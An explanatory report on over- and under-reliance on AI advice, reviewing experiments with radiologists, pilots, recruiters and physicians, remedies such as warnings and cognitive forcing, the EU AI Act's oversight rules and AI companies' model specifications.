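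Even the last column doesn't show how often the models are wrong in everyday use. When the firm updated the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy for the models, so the remaining ones are harder than what most people ask. An answer about a well-known drug probably deserves more trust than these figures imply, and one about an obscure regulation may deserve less.

Reliability also changes from one version of a model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawyer who had learned from the older model to distrust every confident answer would have been too suspicious of the newer one. Conversely, staff whose company moves them to a cheaper model may trust it too much if they assume it is as reliable as the last one.

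A single model can be reliable for one part of a task and unreliable for another. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test in which eight language models extracted data from thousands of published studies. Together they did in less than an hour work that would take a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more, but their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. A researcher who relied on an overall accuracy figure would check the easy variables too much and the hard ones too little.

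Checking a sample of each variable would be better. If 50 randomly chosen entries are all correct, the true error rate for that variable is probably below 6%. With a higher rate, a sample of 50 would contain no errors less than one time in 20. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researcher would need about 300 entries without an error.

Finally, the right weight depends on what information the person has that the AI lacks. If the pharmacist has heard that a ward will close for repairs next month, her forecast contains information that stock records could not supply. Her forecast may deserve most of the weight that month, even if the AI's forecasts are more accurate than hers in every other month.

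### Radiologists with an accurate AI

All three complications affected the radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, giving the probability that each patient had certain conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. A panel of five specialists supplied the right answers.

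The AI algorithm dated from 2019 but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers had given them evidence of this by telling them how it compared with radiologists in earlier tests and showing them 50 examples of its output. Only 16% thought it inaccurate. Yet the radiologists became more accurate on average when shown the clinical history, but not when shown the AI's predictions.

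The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with someone who combined the evidence perfectly. The comparison uses odds because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of a condition. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a lung problem, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then gives a reading that is eight times as common in patients with the problem as in patients without it. If the reading is entirely new evidence, the odds become 8 to 4, a probability of 67%.

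On a scale where 1 means a person uses a source in full, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI 0.26. Each weight is an exponent applied to the odds, so these figures are not directly comparable with the weight of advice. In the example, they would produce a probability of about 34% instead of 67%. Agarwal and colleagues call this pattern automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

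The figure of 0.26 somewhat exaggerates the neglect. The AI and the radiologist use the same X-ray and often detect the same shadow, so a person who gave both sources full weight would count that shadow twice. When Agarwal and colleagues allowed for this overlap in their model, the AI's weight was 0.53, still well short of 1. But the version with 0.26, which assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, described their behaviour better.

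This second mistake can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 60%, and the AI says 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is cause for concern because it is three times the usual rate. But if the shadow were a sign of the condition, the AI would normally have given a much higher figure, so 30% should make the radiologist less worried. Someone who treats the two sources as independent becomes more worried. The researchers estimate that such a person would adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction did make radiologists less accurate.

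The same radiologists therefore relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others, on the same day. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and the radiologists would have done even better to follow it completely. It did harm when it was unsure, because they moved their estimates towards an uninformative number. This makes it less surprising that other radiologists adopted so many wrong mammogram scores, since people can give an aid too little weight on average and still give it too much in the cases where it fails.

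Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with specialists, not by what later happened to the patients. The radiologists received no feedback that might have taught them when to trust the AI, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. With a stronger AI, radiologists who were just as reluctant to rely on it would presumably have missed a larger gain in accuracy.

The researchers then applied the checking rule on a larger scale by asking who should read each X-ray. They assumed that a reading costs about $10 and the AI costs nothing. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. An unaided radiologist's mistakes were as costly as about 12 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. At $100 per missed diagnosis, those mistakes cost about $12 a case, so a $10 reading is unlikely to save more than it costs.

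As a missed diagnosis becomes more costly, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%. In most of those, they should not see the AI's prediction, because they make mistakes in combining it with other evidence. A person who combined the evidence correctly could only benefit from seeing the prediction. Even if such a person were available, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone when a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, because the person would reach the same decision. These calculations leave out legal liability and how patients may feel about a diagnosis that no doctor has looked at.

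### Do people and AI do better together?

By the formula, a combination of two sources should never do worse than the better source alone, because the weaker one can have a weight of zero. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether this holds in practice. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

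People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The outcome depended heavily on which one that was:

| Better alone | Combination compared with the better one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI | −0.54 |
| Human | +0.46 |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Where the AI did better alone than with a person, people's interventions therefore did more harm than good, and more deference would have helped. This is the broadest evidence of under-reliance. People overruled the AI too often or in the wrong cases, but they didn't necessarily distrust it. They followed it enough to do considerably better than they would have alone.

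Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from one earlier study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, well above what either achieved alone.

If the errors were independent, either the person or the AI was right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. So the bird-watchers got most of the available benefit, while people who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

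The standard of comparison is demanding. An organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will be more accurate, and picking the better one after the results are in rewards luck as well as accuracy, especially when the two are close. The average also hides a difference between kinds of work. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse on decisions and 0.19 better on tasks such as writing or making images, though with only 34 results the latter could be chance.

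The experiments also may not have given people a fair opportunity. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the pooled results included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. A person in that position can't find out how good the AI is or how good they are themselves, which are the two numbers used in the formula.

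Humans and AI working together fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.17 standard deviations without feedback and beat it by 0.12 with feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its answers, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, but only 24 results had both explanations and feedback. No experiment in the set varied only feedback, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. The reanalysis weakens the conclusion that people are bad at using AI in general, but not the finding that they used it badly under the conditions researchers usually set up. Many workplaces have similar conditions, because nobody tells a clerk the next day which decisions were right.

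Human and AI judgements can also be combined statistically, and Berger and colleagues note that this reliably beats both parties when the judgements are independent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of humans and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because humans and machines made different errors, which partly cancelled out. This is the situation in which the weaker forecaster still earns a weight of 0.2. The benefit depends on people giving their opinion before they see the AI's, since a doctor who has already read the AI's diagnosis is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

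### What changes as AI improves

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled ended in mid-2023, and AI now outperforms people in more kinds of work than it did then. In November 2025, the best models on AA-Omniscience answered 39% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis reported that the top score had risen to 57% by April 2026, and by late 2026 it was 79% on a harder set of questions.

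An AI's forecast deserves more weight as its errors shrink. If the AI's typical error in forecasting vials fell from 5 to 2 while the pharmacist's stayed at 10, its weight would rise from 0.8 to 0.96. Her forecast would then hardly change the order, and the few minutes it takes her might be better spent elsewhere.

For yes-or-no questions, an AI's remaining errors also become harder to find as it becomes more accurate. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time answers the same 1,000 questions as the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes 100 errors. The person disagrees with 70 of these and with 270 of its correct answers, so about one objection in five is justified. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it makes 10 errors. The person disagrees with seven of these and with 297 correct answers, so only about one objection in 43 is justified.

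If each disagreement takes ten minutes to settle, finding one error takes 49 minutes with the weaker AI and more than seven hours with the stronger one. A reviewer whose last 30 objections were all mistaken will probably stop objecting, and on most questions that will be the right decision.

The reviewer may also never have seen the AI fail. If it is 99% accurate, more than a third of users would see no errors in their first 100 answers, so they would base their trust on the same record a perfect AI would have. The assumption that people catch 70% of its errors is also probably too high. If better models eliminate the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will mostly be the subtle kind that people checking emissions figures usually missed.

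The stronger AI is still preferable, because a person who accepts everything it says makes 10 errors instead of 100, although an organisation that responds by asking it ten times as many questions will end up with as many errors as before. But a general instruction to stay alert is of little use when errors are this rare. The checking rule limits checks to cases where a mistake would be expensive. At £2 a check and one error in 1,000, the pharmacist should check a figure only if a mistake would cost more than £2,000, which means checking a dose of chemotherapy but not the saline.

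## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance should stop people from following wrong recommendations without stopping them from following right ones. A pharmacist who rejected every figure in the stock table would make no commission errors, but would often order the wrong amount. Few researchers who have tested remedies report the two effects separately.

The causes matter too, since a warning may correct a false belief about computers without making a busy person look.

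### A second person, an order to verify and a lesson

Skitka tested several remedies together, using the same simulated aircraft as in the monitoring study. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In the pairs, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The monitoring aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

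The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. With 48 crews of each size, Skitka could easily have missed a reduction of half an error per crew, but would probably have noticed if errors had halved. The co-pilots had their own work and could rely on the same aid, so they may have stopped watching the gauges for the same reasons as the pilots. They may also have made less effort because they were sharing the task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people who watched a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

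The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify them | 3.31 |
| Taught about omission and commission errors, and told to verify | 2.59 |

Crews who had the lesson followed a third fewer wrong instructions than crews with the ordinary training. Skitka reports that the lesson also worked better than simply ordering crews to verify, but this is doubtful because the gap of 0.72 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, based on the published standard deviations. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which had no effect.

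None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A wrong instruction on the screen can remind a trained student to look at the gauge, but when the aid misses an event, nothing appears, and the student has to remember to look while steering. Although the lesson gave students a reason to check, they had no more time to do it. Skitka does not report how often the trained crews followed correct instructions, so we can't rule out that the lesson also made them slower to accept good advice.

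### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

Extra checking does not help if people check the wrong things. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly with AI. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors by opening the pages on each applicant's background.

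Some participants read beforehand that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group.

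Yet the warned participants did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best candidates for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The transcripts contained none of the planted errors, so the extra reading for the second job could not have exposed them. Scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The warned participants rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72, so an employer who relied on such ratings would conclude that the warning had worked.

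Other participants read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. They felt more responsible than the control group (3.50 out of 5 compared with 2.64), but they did not check significantly more or choose better. Attempts to make airline pilots feel accountable had been similarly ineffective. With about 30 people in each group, Kupfer and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect, but they found no evidence that people check more once they know the decision is theirs.

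Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the dashboard condensed its ratings. Half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For the first job, those who saw separate ratings spent 181 seconds on the opening page, compared with 106 seconds for those who saw a single score, perhaps only because three ratings take longer to read than one. They did not check more in any other way, and they chose no better. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend showing less condensed data, which goes beyond what they found.

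The warning chatbot users see most often is a short disclaimer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students were shown advice, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. They switched in 15.9% of cases when they saw the disclaimer prominently displayed and 15.3% when they did not. The margin of error is wide enough that the disclaimer could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

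Kıyak and colleagues think the disclaimer failed because the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that their trust could hardly fall further. The students gave its advice an average weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. The researchers call this underweighting, but the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a student who kept the original diagnosis made no clear mistake.

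Even a warning that lowers trust may not change behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers taught people to be wary of AI as a source. The participants' general trust in AI fell, but false information from an AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. A pharmacist could likewise agree that stock systems make mistakes and still see nothing wrong with 140 vials.

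### Deciding before the advice appears

Designers can also try to make people think at the moment of decision by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts someone who would otherwise accept an answer quickly. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI designers did, for example by making a doctor name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing on 199 people. In each question, participants looked at a picture of a meal and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. In one version, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they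 waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row follows from the other two and is approximate.

| | No AI | AI suggestion and explanation at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

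With forcing, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. But their accuracy seems to have fallen by about five percentage points on the questions where the AI was right, which almost cancelled the benefit. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a better AI. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same percentages would give an overall accuracy of about 69% without forcing and 65% with it.

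The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait. A separate advantage of deciding first is that it provides an independent human judgement to combine with the AI's.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among those who said they enjoyed hard thinking, the share who got the whole answer right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Forcing may therefore be least useful for people who skip checks because they dislike the effort.

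Forcing is harder to design for long documents, which have no single answer to commit to in advance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

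People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. The difference was significant compared with those who considered changes, but not compared with the control group. Participants found considering changes more helpful than identifying assumptions. The exercises did not make people significantly more likely to reject sound drafts.

A further analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, gave the opposite result. People who identified assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe this as consistent with their main results. Open-minded thinkers also did worse in this analysis, so the researchers may have scored accuracy backwards in it. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise works better than an ordinary review.

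### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation should help people find flaws in a wrong answer, but it can also make the answer more convincing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations led people to accept more recommendations, correct or not. It also cites evidence that explanations and sources can make users less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

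The mixed results make more sense if the benefit of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. Suppose the stock system listed what each ward had used to explain its figure of 140 vials. The pharmacist could add up the list in seconds and would get 104. If the explanation were instead that demand usually rises in winter, the pharmacist would have a plausible reason to believe 140 and no quick way to test it.

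*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, with help from a language model. They improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were at greater risk of following wrong advice when it gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the findings. This may be because radiologists can check each step of an argument against the scan but have less to check in a list of plausible conditions.

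Explanations therefore help mainly by making the computer's output take less effort to check. They help less when someone is not looking at the screen or lacks the knowledge to judge the steps. Many people lacked that knowledge when they checked emissions figures against reporting rules.

### Confidence that varies from case to case

Showing an AI's confidence can direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, but only if the confidence differs between right and wrong answers and people notice it. In one version of the meal experiment, the AI displayed its confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. People did no better with this message than with the explanation alone.

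A more elaborate signal had a clearer benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases, each with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians were shown only the recommendations. The others were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

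Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points in each. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points overall, so the ratings may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

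The 7.6-point gain covers sound and flawed recommendations together, so any harm from physicians doubting good advice must have been smaller than the benefit from doubting bad advice, at least when half the advice was bad. The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the test result.

Qazi and colleagues call the ratings a nudge, but the ratings also gave physicians new information, because three other models had in effect offered a second opinion on each case. These second opinions probably explain why the ratings helped where a standing disclaimer did not. One weakness is that the researchers planted the errors. Other models may easily spot an error inserted into a good answer but miss one that ChatGPT made by itself, if they learned from similar data and make the same mistake.

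### Do warnings wear off?

Critics of warnings and forced delays argue that people may learn to click past them, as they do with cookie notices, and that people who do take them seriously may start rejecting good advice.

These trials can't settle the first objection, because participants used each system for a few hours at most, whereas a clerk may see the same message thousands of times a year. There is still good reason to expect warnings to lose their effect. If an aid is right 95% of the time and every answer carries the word "Verify", 19 out of 20 checks will find no error.

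The best response is to warn selectively. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A warning light marks 45 of the wrong answers and 95 of the correct ones. A person who checks only the marked answers makes 140 checks and finds an error in about one of every three. That person has much more reason to keep checking than someone who checks every answer and finds one error in 20. However, five errors will go unmarked, and the person may also assume that unmarked answers don't need checking, which would recreate the omission errors that Skitka's training failed to reduce.

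Selective warnings can also become less effective if too many are false. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation. If the light marked 500 correct answers instead of 95, fewer than one warning in 12 would be justified, and people might reasonably begin to ignore it.

The meal experiment gives the second objection some support, because forcing seems to have led people to get some answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The objection matters most for people who already rely on a system too little, such as the radiologists who gave an accurate AI about half the weight it deserved. A general warning would probably make them do worse. But the objection does not apply to every use of friction, since a hospital could require a second look only where a mistake would do serious harm.

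### What the EU AI Act requires

European law relies heavily on awareness. Besides the duty concerning automation bias, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which became law in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

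Awareness alone will do little to reduce over-reliance, judging by Skitka's lesson and the warning about the recruitment dashboard. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can explain the bias in a manual, but the employer decides how much time an overseer has for each case.

The July regulation also weakened a duty that might have reduced over-reliance. The Act had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

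Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's crews shared one screen and one task, so their failure is not strong evidence against this rule. Two people who look at the images separately may make different errors, provided that neither rushes because the other is also checking. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

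### What AI companies ask of their models

A company that makes a language model can also train it to word its answers differently. Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes how its Claude models should behave, asks them to acknowledge uncertainty, to sound neither more nor less confident than they are, and to encourage independent thinking. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code, for example, may not want to learn to write it.

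A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages needless hedging as well as false confidence, so in principle it guards against both under-reliance and over-reliance. The document also tells models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own.

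The high guessing rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on the AA-Omniscience test suggest that these models do not yet behave as if no answer were better than a wrong one. This is only partial evidence about compliance, because the rates do not measure how sure a model sounds when it is wrong.

Even if a model always reported its uncertainty, this would help users only if the model were more uncertain when it was more likely to be wrong. In the experiment with an AI partner, hedges that matched the AI's own uncertainty did not significantly change what people accepted.
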